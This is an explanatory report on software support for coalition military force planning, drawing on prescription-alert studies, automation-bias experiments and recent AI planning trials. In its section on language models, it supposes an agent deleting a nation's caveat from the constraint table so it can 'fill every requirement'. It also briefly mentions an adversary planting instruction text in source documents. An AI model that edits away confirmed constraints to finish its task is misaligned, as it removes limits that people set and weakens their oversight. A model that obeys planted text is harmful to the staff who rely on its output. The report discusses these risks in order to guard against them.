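Planners in a coalition that forms quickly in a crisis may have many policies to follow and little time to prepare or train together. In *Agent Support for Policy-Driven Collaborative Mission Planning*, Sycara, Norman and colleagues (2010) ran experiments in which software agents advised human planners on how to apply policies correctly and caught possible violations. They concluded that agents can effectively prevent violations "with no significant extra cost".

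That phrase means that chance could explain any difference in cost, not that there was no difference. A low cost is also not always a good sign, because a planner who ignores the advice may save money by breaking a rule.

*Agent Support for Policy-Driven Mission Planning Under Constraints* (Sensoy, Masato and colleagues, 2010) describes a comparison closer to the choice between warning and blocking in a force planning tool. Human subjects planned with agents that detected violations and gave advice (similar to the dismissible warning in the list above), with transparent enforcement of the policies (similar to the block), or with neither. The last condition is needed to show how many violations planners would have avoided anyway.

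The rules in a real force plan may be harder to check. *Agent Support for Mission Planning Under Policy Constraints* (Burnett, Masato and colleagues, 2008) describes coalition policies as generally public, unambiguous statements of how members are expected to behave. But some national caveats are secret or vague, so an agent would miss violations of them.

A block may also push planners to work around the tool. They can telephone the unit, or relabel the night patrol as checkpoint duty so that the caveat no longer applies. The plan in the tool then obeys every rule but differs from what the staff intend to do. It would be better to let planners override the rule and to record who did so.

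### Evidence from prescriptions

Hospitals have used written reasons and second approvals for years in software that checks prescriptions. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions*, studied a Shanghai hospital for eye, ear, nose and throat disorders that used all four designs. In 2024 its software flagged 123,914 prescriptions as inappropriate and handled them at three levels:

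| Level | What the doctor had to do | Prescriptions flagged | Share stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reminder | Nothing | 52,146 | 1% |
| Warning | Revise the prescription or write a reason | 68,341 | 54% |
| Block | Revise the prescription | 3,427 | 97% |

The differences are very large, but the hospital did not assign the levels at random. It used reminders for drugs that did not suit the diagnosis and mostly used warnings for wrong doses and quantities, which a doctor can often fix by changing a number. The researchers also did not independently check whether the flags were right, so some of the stopped prescriptions may have been correct.

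Doctors gave written reasons for 25,844 prescriptions, and 97% of these went ahead. A doctor who writes a reason has usually already decided to go ahead, so this figure does not show that asking for reasons is useless. Any benefit would come from doctors who changed the prescription instead of defending it, and the study cannot separate that effect from the effect of the warning itself.

Prescriptions could go out without the second approval. When a pharmacist was online, the system sent them any prescription with a written reason, and if they did not answer within 30 seconds, it went out. Pharmacists reviewed only 1,384 prescriptions and ran out of time on 295 of them. They turned down 220, but a doctor who disagreed could write another reason and issue the prescription anyway. Doctors rejected the pharmacist's decision 60 times, and 58 of those prescriptions went out. But 139 of the 220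 did not go out, so a second opinion seems to have had some influence even without a veto.

Written reasons may work better when colleagues can read them. *Use of behavioral economics and social psychology to improve treatment* describes an American trial in which doctors who ordered an antibiotic against the guidelines had to justify it in their own words. The justification went into the patient's record, where other clinicians could see it. If the doctor wrote nothing, a note that no justification was given appeared there instead.

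The pilot, *Behavioral interventions to reduce inappropriate antibiotic prescribing*, suppressed these alerts for patients whose other illnesses exempted them from the guidelines. According to *The effectiveness of behavioral economics-informed interventions on physician behavioral change*, a review of such trials, the pilot found no significant effect, but its estimate was so imprecise that the odds of a prescription could have halved or doubled. In the larger trial, inappropriate prescribing fell by 7 percentage points more than in the comparison group. The gain was modest, but it came from a design that left the decision with the doctor.

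Blocks can do harm when the rule does not fit the case. Penn Medicine describes a trial of a "nearly hard stop" on ordering warfarin, a blood thinner, together with an antibiotic that interacts with it. Doctors gave up the order after 57.2% of alerts, compared with 13.5% in the control group. The university's review board ended the trial after about six months because four patients had not received one of the drugs when they needed it, though none came to harm. In force planning, a similar block might hold back a medical helicopter if nobody had recorded that its government lifted a restriction the day before.

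A block also cannot stop violations that the software does not recognise. In the Shanghai hospital, the ordering system's default dose for a nasal spray was two sprays per nostril, but the checking software treated this as two sprays in total. Children aged 3 to 11 should have had one spray per nostril, so they could get twice the right dose without any alert. The software flagged two to four prescriptions for the spray a month until pharmacists revised the rule in April 2024, and it flagged 3,022 in May. A coalition could make the same mistake if, when applying a ceiling of 600 people, one headquarters counted by deployment and another counted everyone in the country at once.

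### When people stop reading the warnings

Most of the evidence on prescription alerts is favourable. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, a review of 69 studies, found that 58 reported better prescribing, including 8 of the 13 randomised trials, although most of the studies did not meet the reviewers' quality criteria. But the review also cites an earlier finding that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of drug safety alerts.

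Alert fatigue is the tendency to dismiss alerts because there are too many of them or too few are relevant. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* explains how false alarms can lead clinicians to override alerts out of habit, so that they also miss the ones that could prevent harm.

False warnings can easily outnumber real ones in a force plan. Suppose a tool checks 1,000 matches, of which 20 break a rule. If it catches all 20 but also wrongly flags 10% of the other 980, it gives 118 warnings, and only about one in six is real. Checking them all at five minutes each would take nearly ten hours. Halving the false warnings would remove 49 of them without losing a real one, so staff might gain more from updating old caveats than from making the warnings more forceful.

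It is hard to tell when alert fatigue has set in. *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support* (Ray, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) examined 22 systematic reviews and found only one that defined how to measure it. That review used the number of alerts, which does not show how people respond to them.

The override rate can mislead too. If a planner gets 50 warnings in a week, 10 of them real, and overrides 40, she may have dismissed only the 40 false ones, or all 10 real ones and 30 false ones. The override rate is 80% either way. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* gives a medical example in which users overrode more than half of the alerts about blood pressure treatment. Their most common reasons included plans to repeat the measurement or discuss it with the patient, which suggests they had read the alert and had a sensible reason to wait.

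Ray and colleagues propose measuring the share of alerts that people handle appropriately and looking for a significant, sustained fall from an established baseline, after allowing for other causes. They have not yet validated this measure. A headquarters could try it by having a second officer review a sample of warnings each month. The sample would include some warnings that planners obeyed, because a planner who accepts the tool's output without enough checking (automation bias) could give up a good unit over a false warning.

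Common remedies are to sort alerts by severity and to require reasons only for overriding the serious ones. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* reports that both proved feasible in single-site studies, which are weak evidence that they would work in a multinational headquarters. A planner also has more time than a doctor with a patient in the room, so she may read more of the warnings.

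### Matching the response to the rule

In a coalition, it makes more sense to start with who has the authority to waive a rule than with how important the rule is, because importance does not settle how a tool should enforce it. *Implementation of mandatory opioid prescribing limits in North Carolina* describes how health systems put the same legal limits into their software through alerts that doctors could ignore, alerts that required a response, and pre-filled amounts for 3, 5 or 7 days.

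The tool should also allow more in drafts than in orders. A draft that puts nation B's infantry on night patrol harms nobody, and the staff may need it to show nation B what an exception would achieve. *Requirements for Aligned, Dynamic Resolution of Conflicts in Operational Constraints* (Jones, Wray and Laird, 2025) considers situations where no course of action satisfies every rule. In such a situation, a tool that blocked every violation in a draft would leave the planner with no plan to show the people who could change a rule.

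These considerations suggest the following arrangement, though no trial has compared it with the alternatives:

| Type of rule | In a draft | Before orders go out | Who can waive it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | Warning | Block | Only the body that made it, if anyone |
| National caveat | Warning and a request to the nation | Second approval, from that nation | The nation's government |
| Alliance rule | Warning | Written reason, or second approval for serious cases | The commander or the Council |
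| Planner's preference | Effect on the score | No check | The planner |

A block suits a legal limit that software can test reliably, such as the Swedish parliament's ceiling of 1,700 people in ground and special forces units. Nobody at NATO headquarters can raise that number, so letting planners override the block by giving a written reason would only encourage them to exceed their authority. If applying a law depends on judgement, such as whether an attack is imminent, the tool should refer the case to a legal adviser, who can decide whether the law applies but cannot waive it. Someone also has to be on duty to lift a mistaken block quickly, or it may cause the kind of delay that ended the warfarin trial.

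For a national caveat, the second approver must be someone who can speak for that nation. Unlike in the Shanghai hospital, silence must count as refusal, because a government hasn't agreed until it says so. Since a government may take a day or more to reply, the tool should send the request while the plan is still a draft and keep a version that doesn't depend on the answer. If the caveat is secret, the tool could show only that the match needs nation B's approval, although even this would suggest to nation B's partners that a restriction exists.

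Alliance rules leave more room for discretion. Suppose headquarters requires three days of overlap when one frigate relieves another, and a planner can manage only two. She probably has a good reason, and the commander's staff can judge it if she writes it down. The antibiotic trial suggests that the tool should show her reason to colleagues, or a note such as "no reason given" if she leaves it blank. The commander could require second approval for only a few rules, such as minimum rest after a deployment, that a planner under pressure to fill a requirement might break too readily.

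The tool doesn't need to interrupt a planner who goes against a preference. If she prefers units that have trained together and then picks one that hasn't trained with the others, the tool can show the lost points beside the match. A pop-up for every such choice would make her more likely to dismiss the next warning, which might be about nation B's caveat.

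## Do planners catch a bad selection?

Many bad selections break no rule that software can check. In the six-unit example, nation C's engineers passed every test, and only a planner who had heard about their bridging equipment could have known they were the wrong choice.

A planner who reviews the tool's proposal can err by accepting a wrong selection or by overriding a right one. Automation bias leads to the first error. The second can come from algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a machine's advice even when it is better than one's own judgement.

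### When review makes a plan worse

Suppose a tool proposes 200 matches, of which 20 are wrong. A planner spots 60% of the wrong ones and finds a good unit for each, but she also replaces 5% of the right ones with worse units. She removes 12 errors and adds 9, so the plan has 17 errors instead of 20.

The developers then improve the tool so that only 10 matches are wrong, and the planner works as before. She now removes 6 errors and adds 9.5 on average, which leaves 13.5 errors instead of 10.

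If e is the share of matches that are wrong, c the share of wrong matches she corrects and f the share of right matches she spoils, her review reduces the number of errors only if:

e · c > (1 − e) · f

If a planner catches 60% of wrong matches (c) and wrongly rejects 5% of correct ones (f), her review removes as many errors as it adds when one match in 13 is wrong. If the tool is wrong less often than that, her review adds more errors than it removes.

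With the improved tool, review is still worthwhile if a missed error does more than about 1.6 times the damage of a bad override. That seems plausible in force planning, where engineers without bridges might hold up a brigade at a river, while a needless swap might lose only a few points. A headquarters would still need to know c and f for its own planners, which the experiments so far mostly haven't measured.

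### Following wrong advice

The largest experiment with a military scenario used members of the public. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) showed 9,000 adults in nine countries pictures of aircraft and gave them seven or ten seconds to decide whether each belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's. Participants then usually received a recommendation, supposedly from a human analyst or an AI algorithm, and could change their answer. The researchers chose at random whether the recommendation was right.

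Participants changed 23% of the answers they had a chance to change. When the advice came from AI, the estimated rate was 20% among people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25% among those with a moderate amount and 16% among those with the most. But people should change an answer when the advice is good, so these figures don't measure how often they were misled.

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment*, ran the same experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy for future officers. They compared the cadets with 702 members of the public from the earlier survey who were of similar age and had attended university. They measured errors only on the easier pictures, which participants could check against a guide. When the AI's advice was wrong, the estimated chance of following it was 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public.

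The researchers suggest that military education may explain the difference between the cadets and the public. That could be right, but the public also took the survey three years earlier. A person's background in AI did not significantly predict these errors once the analysis controlled for group, so a course on AI may not give headquarters staff the same protection the cadets had.

Other estimates are far higher. *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement* (Brittain-Hale and Soldaat, 2026) cites research in which people accepted 60% to 80% of automated recommendations even when these were demonstrably wrong. Part of the gap may exist because the cadets had already given an answer and had to change it to follow the AI, whereas a planner who receives a finished force plan can accept it by doing nothing.

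The aircraft experiment also tested only whether people follow bad advice, not whether they notice what the tool leaves out. In force planning, missing an omission may be the more common error. For example, when an outdated record keeps a frigate out of the plan, the planner sees no recommendation to question.

### Refusing right advice

Kahn and colleagues found much more apparent distrust of AI advice than blind acceptance. They counted cadets as rejecting correct advice in 44.4% of trials and the public in 45.1%, so the cadets' greater care about bad advice did not make them more willing to accept good advice.

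These figures probably overstate the distrust. The 236 cadets each had five easier rounds, and about four-ninths of rounds included AI advice, so there should be about 524 trials with advice. The comparison covers 516, close to that total, so it seems to include trials where the advice agreed with the cadet's first answer. The researchers counted advice as followed only if the cadet switched to it, so a cadet who was right from the start would count as having rejected correct advice. They also acknowledge that their measure cannot separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's first answer.

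Distrust of an automated system can still be deadly. The researchers cite the American cruiser USS Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew relied on their own mistaken judgement instead. A study abstract quoted in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026) also reports strong algorithm aversion in military decisions, especially when the risk of collateral damage was high.

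People may accept more of a tool's advice if they can change some of it. In Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey's *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), participants forecasting students' test scores were much more willing to use an imperfect algorithm when they could adjust its forecasts, even within tight limits. Their forecasts were better as a result. A planner who can pin a few units might also be readier to accept the rest of the plan. But unlike adjusting one forecast, pinning a unit can change the rest of the plan. Pinning nation A's engineers kept its infantry at home and left the night patrols unfilled.

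### The CADET experiment

CADET, the Course of Action Development and Evaluation Tool, was an American planning program begun in 1996. A commander supplied a rough concept of a battle, and the program expanded it into a detailed schedule of up to 500 actions. *Decision Aids for Adversarial Planning in Military Operations* (Kott, Budd and colleagues, 2016) describes an experiment that compared CADET's plans with those of human staffs.

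A test of CADET used five brigade-sized attacks from past US Army exercises, for which staffs had already written plans by hand. The researchers estimated that each handwritten plan had taken about 16 person-hours. CADET produced its own plan for each attack in under two minutes. A retired officer then spent about 20 minutes on each CADET plan and changed or deleted no more than 2–3% of the entries.

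Nine Army and Marine officers, seven serving and two recently retired, judged the plans. Each graded four plans, each from a different attack, without knowing how they were made. To hide the plans' origins, the researchers prepared every plan in two styles, one that looked machine-made and one with the spelling mistakes and inconsistent abbreviations of a busy staff.

On a scale of 1 to 10, where 5 meant typical Army quality, the CADET plans averaged 4.2 and the staff plans 4.4. The judges disagreed widely, with a standard deviation of about 2. Nine judges each graded four plans, which gives about 18 grades for each kind of plan and a margin of error of roughly 1.3 points either way on the difference between the averages. The experiment could therefore have missed a true average difference of a full point in either direction.

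The study is good evidence that software could produce a plan of broadly similar quality in a small fraction of the time, but it does not show whether officers spot faults, because nobody planted any or counted how many the judges found. Some judges objected to the amount of detail, and a judge could give a plan 4 out of 10 for that reason while missing a battalion in the wrong place.

The retired officer's edits are closer to a review of a force plan, but nobody checked whether he found all the mistakes. For a plan of 500 actions, 20 minutes allows 2.4 seconds per action. CADET's users also had trouble following its output, although it came in the Army's standard table of tasks and times. Kott and colleagues suggest that such a table works well as shorthand for one's own thinking but is a poor way to follow someone else's. If so, a planner reviewing a machine's selection is at a disadvantage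 compared with one who made the selection herself.

Plans made by hand have faults too. Ground, Kott and Budd (2016), in *Coalition-based Planning of Military Operations*, list common ones, such as giving a unit more work than it can do or relying on support that is out of range. Planners who wanted drones to watch a target continuously tended to forget the time needed to refuel and maintain them between flights. CADET marked overcommitted units as questionable and kept planning, so the user could see the rest of the plan when deciding whether to correct the problem or accept it.

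### Officers with newer tools

In the US Air Force's second DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming) experiment, in summer 2025, seven teams built software to choose the best available weapon for a given target. According to the U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025), the software was about as accurate as people and gave recommendations in under ten seconds. Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. That is about 300 solutions per problem, which would take an officer five hours to review at one minute each.

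Some of the options were unworkable. Major General Robert Claude, quoted in The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, gave the example of a weapon with an infrared sensor proposed for use in cloudy weather. A person who knows the forecast can easily catch that error. The published results do not include the number of such errors the operators caught.

The third experiment, in September 2025, gave American, Canadian and British operators more complicated problems, such as protecting a disabled ship. Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that the best tool produced courses of action in under a minute, and 97% of them were viable and tactically valid. People working without the tools took about 19 minutes, and 48% of their options met that standard.

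The test conditions favoured the software. Colonel John Ohlund, who leads the programme, told Breaking Defense (*Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment*, 2026) that the problems were deliberately outside the operators' normal training and that the operators had one hour to solve them. The company behind the best tool had reformatted all the briefing material so that its program could read it. Ohlund also said that none of the tools was ready for operational use.

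In later experiments, operators acted more like reviewers. Henley's *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* describes how Air Force and Space Force personnel tested a set of tools together in May 2026 and looked for weaknesses in how they reached decisions. One captain said his team could now complete five or six tasks in the 50 to 60 minutes that one used to take. That leaves about ten minutes per task, including any checking. The early findings that Ohlund gave DefenseScoop for *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026) were about speed and the number of viable options.

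Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* reports that scenarios in the latest DASH included changes to the rules of engagement while crews were working. Such changes could be a good test of how well crews review the tool's options, because an option that was allowed when the tool proposed it may be forbidden a few minutes later. For that, the Air Force would have to count how many newly forbidden options the crews let through.

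None of these tasks is very close to choosing forces for a coalition:

| Experiment | What it shares with force selection | What is different |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft identification | A person can keep or change an answer after receiving advice | There is one yes/no answer, and on the easier pictures a guide settles it |
| CADET | Many tasks compete for the same units | The commander already has the units and is planning a battle |
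| DASH 2 | Software matches limited assets to a list of needs | The match takes minutes, and no government has to offer the weapon |
| DASH 3 | Officers from several nations compare complete options | The problems are tactical and last an hour |

DASH 2 is the closest to force planning in mathematical form, since matching weapons to targets is also an assignment problem. A force planner usually has days rather than minutes, which should help her, but she may not learn that a selection was bad until the unit arrives without its equipment. People in the aircraft experiment got immediate feedback on five practice pictures, while a force planner may never get clear feedback on that many of her own overrides.

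### Which remedies have evidence behind them?

One remedy is to make the planner choose before she sees the tool's answer. This is a "cognitive forcing function", a type of design that *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) lists among the ways to reduce over-reliance. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested several such designs with about 200 people choosing healthier ingredients for meals. Some participants had to decide first, some had to wait for the AI's suggestion and some had to ask for it. As a group, these designs reduced reliance on wrong suggestions more than explanations alone did, but people liked the most effective ones least.

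Before seeing the tool's plan, the staff could choose units for a few critical requirements and then compare their choices with the tool's. Having them write a whole force plan first would defeat the tool's purpose, which is to save that work. A difference would only be a reason to look closer, because using the best unit for one requirement, such as nation A's engineers in the six-unit example, may weaken the rest of the plan.

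Showing alternatives is popular with designers, but the evidence for it is weaker because every team in the naval planning experiment had them, which left no comparison group. Alternatives built on the same outdated record will share its mistake. Showing alternatives is more useful for catching a badly chosen weight, because a planner who sees a plan with night patrols beside one without them may ask why the program ranked the second higher.

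Hard questions about a plan may help planners more than additional plans would. In one brigade, an officer used an AI tool to write such questions about the staff's plan, including what would happen to the artillery schedule if the main force broke through 30 minutes early. He then took them to a planning meeting. The Modern War Institute published this account of one unit's experience. It isn't a test of the method, but the method at least directs attention to assumptions. For a force plan, planners might ask which unit's absence would do the most damage and when anyone last confirmed that that unit could deploy.

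Explanations might help planners who reject good selections but make more trusting planners worse at catching bad ones. The abstract quoted by Schneier on Security reports that explanations reduced algorithm aversion and led people to consider recommendations more thoughtfully. Kahn and colleagues cite research suggesting that explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust, particularly among people who know little about AI.

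Planting errors is promising because it would measure how well planners catch bad selections and train them to do it better. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, quoted by Kahn and colleagues, found that people made significantly more automation bias errors with a tool that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. Occasional failures in training might keep planners alert, but could also make them suspicious of good selections.

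An exercise to test whether planners catch bad selections would need both wrong matches and right ones that look odd. If a planner caught 12 of 20 planted errors, her catch rate would be 60%, but with so few trials the true rate could be from about 39% to 78%. To narrow that range, the headquarters would have to pool results from several planners or repeat the exercise. It would also have to keep the planted errors out of the real plan.

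The argument for giving planners more time rests mostly on common sense. Participants in the aircraft experiment changed more answers in the harder rounds, but those rounds combined time limits with more heavily obscured pictures, so the effect of time alone is unclear. Extra time helps a force planner if she can use it to check something, for example by calling nation C's liaison officer, but if she only rereads the same database entry, she will probably reach the same conclusion.

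### The case against frequent overrides

Someone who trusts the tool could argue that so much checking encourages people to interfere, and that a headquarters that often overrides its software has wasted its money. The DASH figures partly support this argument. The table assumes that planners replace some of the tool's options with their own and that 48% of the replacements are valid, as in DASH 3. It shows the result for a tool whose options are 97% valid, like the best one in DASH 3, and for a tool at 70%, the level of one algorithm in DASH 2 before a proposed correction.

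| What the planners do | Valid options, 97% tool | Valid options, 70% tool |
|---|---|---|
| Accept everything | 97% | 70% |
| Replace only the invalid options | 98% | 84% |
| Replace a quarter of the options at random | 85% | 65% |

With the better tool, perfect fault-finding gains little more than one percentage point, while random overriding loses 12. With the weaker tool, perfect fault-finding gains 14 points, so close review is well worth the effort. The figures come from different tasks, and real planners would fall between perfect and random, but the same number of overrides can help or hurt depending on which selections planners replace.

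The argument is weaker for a coalition than for an air battle. A validity score of 97% is reliable only if the evaluators know everything that makes an option valid, and a force planning tool often lacks the most important fact, such as an unrecorded caveat or a broken bridge-layer. A planner who overrides a selection because she knows such a fact is adding information, but if she does it because nation A's engineers score higher than nation C's, she is usually redoing the program's arithmetic without seeing the other lines of the plan. Both overrides look the same in the finished draft, which is another reason to record why she made the change.

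## What changes when language models draft the plan?

Much of the information a solver lacks is already written down in orders, nations' offers or liaison officers' emails. A language model, a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next, can read these documents in minutes and turn them into entries for the solver. It can also write the whole plan, which is riskier because the model has no built-in way to guarantee that the plan obeys the rules.

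### Rules in a solver and rules in a prompt

In the six-unit example, once the staff have entered nation B's caveat, the solver cannot return a plan that puts B-infantry on night patrol, no matter how many points the battalion would add.

A language model writes a plan one word or part of a word at a time, picking each from a range of likely continuations. It doesn't choose the plan from a set of permitted answers, so if the planner includes nation B's caveat in the prompt (the written instructions to the model), a plan that breaks the caveat becomes less likely but is still possible. Such a plan would also look like a good one, with the right format and a sensible reason beside each unit.

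Recent models follow instructions well, but a long force plan gives them many chances to make mistakes. If a model follows the rules on 99% of lines and its errors are independent, a 200-line plan will contain two violations on average and has a 13% chance of containing none. In practice the errors would probably cluster, because a model that misreads one caveat may repeat the mistake on every line the caveat affects.

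### A combined design, step by step

A headquarters can use the language model to process documents and leave the selection to a solver. Park, Shim and Kim (2026) propose part of such a design in *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System*. Two of them work for South Korea's defence ministry and its defence research agency. In their design, a language model extracts the tasks, purpose and constraints from the higher headquarters' order. Other AI programs then develop several courses of action, simulate each against the enemy's most likely course of action, and compare their chances of success and expected damage. The commander sees the reasons for the ranking and keeps the final authority.

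Park and colleagues consider the first step, mission analysis, the one that needs the most precision, because an error there is likely to produce flawed courses of action. They have not tested the design. It also assumes a commander who already has his forces, and the constraint in their worked example is a river. For a coalition, the staff would need to add a solver that enforces national limits and a program that checks the result. The process could then run as follows:

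1. The planner gives the model the commander's guidance, the list of requirements and the nations' offers. The model drafts a table of requirements and constraints, with the sentence that each entry came from.
2. A person compares every entry with its sentence, corrects it and confirms it.
3. The solver selects units under the confirmed constraints.
4. A separate program checks the selection, and a planner reviews it.
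5. The model writes the selection up as a draft order. The checker compares the units, dates and places in the draft with the solver's table before the order goes to the commander.

The last comparison is necessary because the model can introduce an error after the solver has finished. It might write "day 16" instead of "day 15", or name a battalion for a requirement the solver left unfilled.

### A caveat lost in translation

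Errors in the first step are harder to catch, because the solver will faithfully enforce whatever the table contains. Here are four that could occur in the six-unit example, each with a different change to the nations' offers:

| Text in the offer | Model's entry | Solver's plan with that entry | Correct plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nation B's infantry will not patrol at night | No entry | 24 points, with B-infantry on night patrol | 19 points |
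| Nation A will send one of its two units | Two units available | 21 points, with both of nation A's units | 19 points |
| Nation C's engineers are "einsatzbereit bis Tag 15" | Ready by day 15 | 19 points, with C-engineers | 15 points, with A-engineers and no night patrols |
| Nation B's infantry will not patrol at night unless its own medical helicopters are on call | No night patrols | 19 points, with A-infantry | 24 points, with B-infantry and B-helicopter |

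The German phrase in the third row is ambiguous because "bis" can mean "by" or "until". If nation C meant "until", its engineers will leave on the day the operation needs them.

In the first three rows, the error makes the plan score higher than the correct one. Removing a constraint can never lower the best possible score, and the solver will violate the missing constraint wherever that raises the score. A lost caveat is therefore most likely to affect the plan when it concerns a unit the solver would otherwise select. In the fourth row, the model lost an exception instead, so the coalition misses a better plan but breaks no rule.

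The checker won't find any of these errors if it uses the same table as the solver. It needs another source, such as a form that the nation filled in itself or a second model's version of the table. Suppose the offers contain 80 caveats and each model misses 5% of them. One model alone would miss four. If the two models' errors were unrelated, an average of 0.2 caveats would be missed by both. If the second model missed half of the caveats that the first one missed, both would miss two.

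If each entry must include its source sentence, a simple program can search for that sentence in the original document and reject the entry if it isn't there. This catches caveats that the model made up. To find omissions, the staff also need a list of every sentence in the offers that produced no entry. The nation's own representative is the best person to check both the entries and the list, because they would quickly notice a missing exception.

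Some entries in the draft don't correspond to any sentence in the order. Park and colleagues distinguish tasks that the order states from implied tasks, which a commander adds on his own judgement because the stated ones depend on them. For example, an order to take a hill might imply securing the road to it. A planner can check a stated task against the text, but only someone who understands the operation can judge whether an implied task is necessary or whether the model has left one out.

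### The prompt and the sources

The prompt is a new control point, and a short phrase in it can have a large effect. Suppose a planner uses an agent, meaning a language model that can run other programs and act on their results. The planner tells it to "fill every requirement", but the solver finds no plan that does. If the agent can edit the constraint table, it may comply by deleting nation B's caveat and running the solver again. The staff should therefore let the agent propose changes to confirmed constraints but not make them.

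A commander's intent is hard to express in a prompt. According to Army Research Laboratory's *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning* (2026), communicating intent to machines across a team of soldiers and systems is a major scientific hurdle. The laboratory's experimental planning tool, COA-GPT, lets leaders direct its agents by drawing on a shared map. A line on a map shows where a unit should go more precisely than a sentence does, but a map is a poor way to express a condition such as "unless the minister agrees".

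The choice of sources is another control point. A model given both Canada's 2003 and 2006 orders for Afghanistan might take a constraint from the wrong one, so someone has to decide which documents are in force and record their dates. An adversary could also plant a document in the collection containing text that the model treats as an instruction. Even with the same prompt and sources, a new version of the model may produce a different table, so the staff should compare its entries with the ones they confirmed before.

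### What NATO has published about Maven

NATO's Maven Smart System, made by the American company Palantir, connects the alliance's command systems and runs AI applications on their data. NATO's 2025 announcement of the purchase, quoted by Janes, listed planning among the system's uses, along with intelligence, targeting and faster decisions. *NATO Maven Smart System Achieves Full Technical Operational Capability* (NATO Joint Warfare Centre, 2026) reports that the system reached full technical operational capability on 22 June 2026 and can run any AI model, including models from Mistral AI in France and Meta in the United States. NATO has also accredited it for use on a classified network.

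The most specific public examples come from exercises. In Steadfast Deterrence, which ended on 13 May 2026 and involved about 8,000 staff, Maven automated the scripting of events and the opposing force's responses. NATO Joint Warfare Centre (2026) reports that nearly 550 staff used it to run the exercise, and that every headquarters in Allied Command Operations, the command under SACEUR, now uses it for awareness and decisions. Rozouvan (2026), in *Maven Smart System achieves full operating capability with NATO*, reports that more than 50 applications were in use by the end of 2025. These reports suggest that Maven supports planning staffs, but writing exercise events is a very different task from choosing a nation's engineers for a real operation.

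NATO officers have described in more detail how Maven controls access to data. In SIGNAL Media's *NATO's 'Digital Lethality Branch' Breaks Records in Drive for Alliance-Wide Interoperability*, Lieutenant Colonel Ash Lubecke, the AI chief of NATO's Maven team, says that a nation can limit how NATO shares or uses the intelligence it provides. NATO staff who own the data then decide how to build those limits into the system. For example, if a nation marks an image "not for targeting", a tag in the file can keep it out of targeting work. The team's director, Colonel Arnel David, says that NATO owns all the data in its system and controls the software updates.

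These tags restrict the use of information, but the same method could apply to national caveats, which restrict the use of troops. If someone attached the caveat to the battalion's record, a search for units to patrol at night could exclude B-infantry, though NATO's accounts of Maven do not describe such a use. A tag could also cause a new error, because if nation B marks its caveat as unavailable for planning, the model will draft the plan as if the battalion had no restriction. The published accounts also do not specify whether a NATO officer may change an entry that a nation supplied.

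They also don't describe who must approve a plan that staff have drafted with Maven. The accreditation allows NATO to operate the system "for everything, including exercises, missions and activities", David said, but that is permission to use the software. Lubecke, discussing how to coordinate weapons and vehicles in a land battle, told SIGNAL Media that machines must communicate directly and that "the human can only get involved when they have to", though humans must keep enough control to change the outcome of a fight that is going badly. His remark isn't evidence of how NATO approves force plans.

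### Thunderforge and the 36% figure

Thunderforge is an American project to bring AI agents into military planning. The Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), the Pentagon office that works with commercial technology companies, awarded the prototype contract to Scale AI in March 2025. DefenseScoop's *Combatant commands to get new generative AI tech for operational planning, wargaming* (2025) quotes documents in which DIU called for faster planning "while maintaining rigor and human judgment". The military wanted software that could summarise large amounts of information, draft plans and orders, and run wargames to compare courses of action. The first users were to be the American commands for the Indo-Pacific and Europe.

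DIU expected the early versions to support campaign development, strategic assessment and "theater-wide resource allocation". Resource allocation could include choosing units, but it could also mean dividing fuel or surveillance flights among units already in place. Defense One's *INDOPACOM brings AI to wargaming exercise* (June 2025) reported that the Indo-Pacific command was about to use its Thunderforge work in the Pacific Sentry exercise, where staff face a simulated enemy. Scale AI describes the workflows as "always under human oversight", a phrase that doesn't specify who must approve what.

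The best-known performance figure comes from the vendor Scale AI, whose sponsored page, *Test More Courses of Action (COAs) and Plan 36% Faster*, promises to cut strategic and operational planning time by 36%. *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising material published by Breaking Defense, reports more narrowly that planning teams completed mission analysis 36% faster and that their work was at least as good as that of control groups. It attributes the test to an unnamed "leading defense research organization" and does not give the number of teams.

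Mission analysis is only one part of planning. If it takes a third of the total planning time, cutting it by 36% saves 12% of the total. "36% faster" is also ambiguous. If it means that teams worked at 1.36 times their former speed, mission analysis took about 26% less time. A test with control groups could still be good evidence, but nobody can judge it until the organisation publishes its methods and results.

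Scale AI's *The Agentic Coalition* (2026) proposes AI agents for NATO, though its recommendations are the company's and not NATO's rules. For now, agents would act on their own only in urgent, reversible matters, such as redirecting surveillance or drafting courses of action. A person would approve operational tasking and explicitly authorise anything involving escalation or lethal force. For a NATO mission such as air policing over the Baltic states, agents would only make recommendations, because several national legal systems apply.

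The proposal would let nations keep their raw data and share only what their agents produce from it, such as alerts, assessments and updated plans. A planner at headquarters could not then check a summary against its source. If nation B's agent summarises a long list of restrictions as "available for patrols", only nation B can discover the mistake, so one of its officers should approve the summary before it leaves the country.

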